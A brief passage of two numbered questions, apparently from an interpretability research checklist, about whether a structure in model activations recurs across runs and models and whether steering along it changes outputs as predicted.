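6. Does it recur across training runs and in other models, by a measure calibrated for width and for the search over layers?
7. Does changing the activation along the shape change the output as predicted, and more accurately than simpler changes of the same size?
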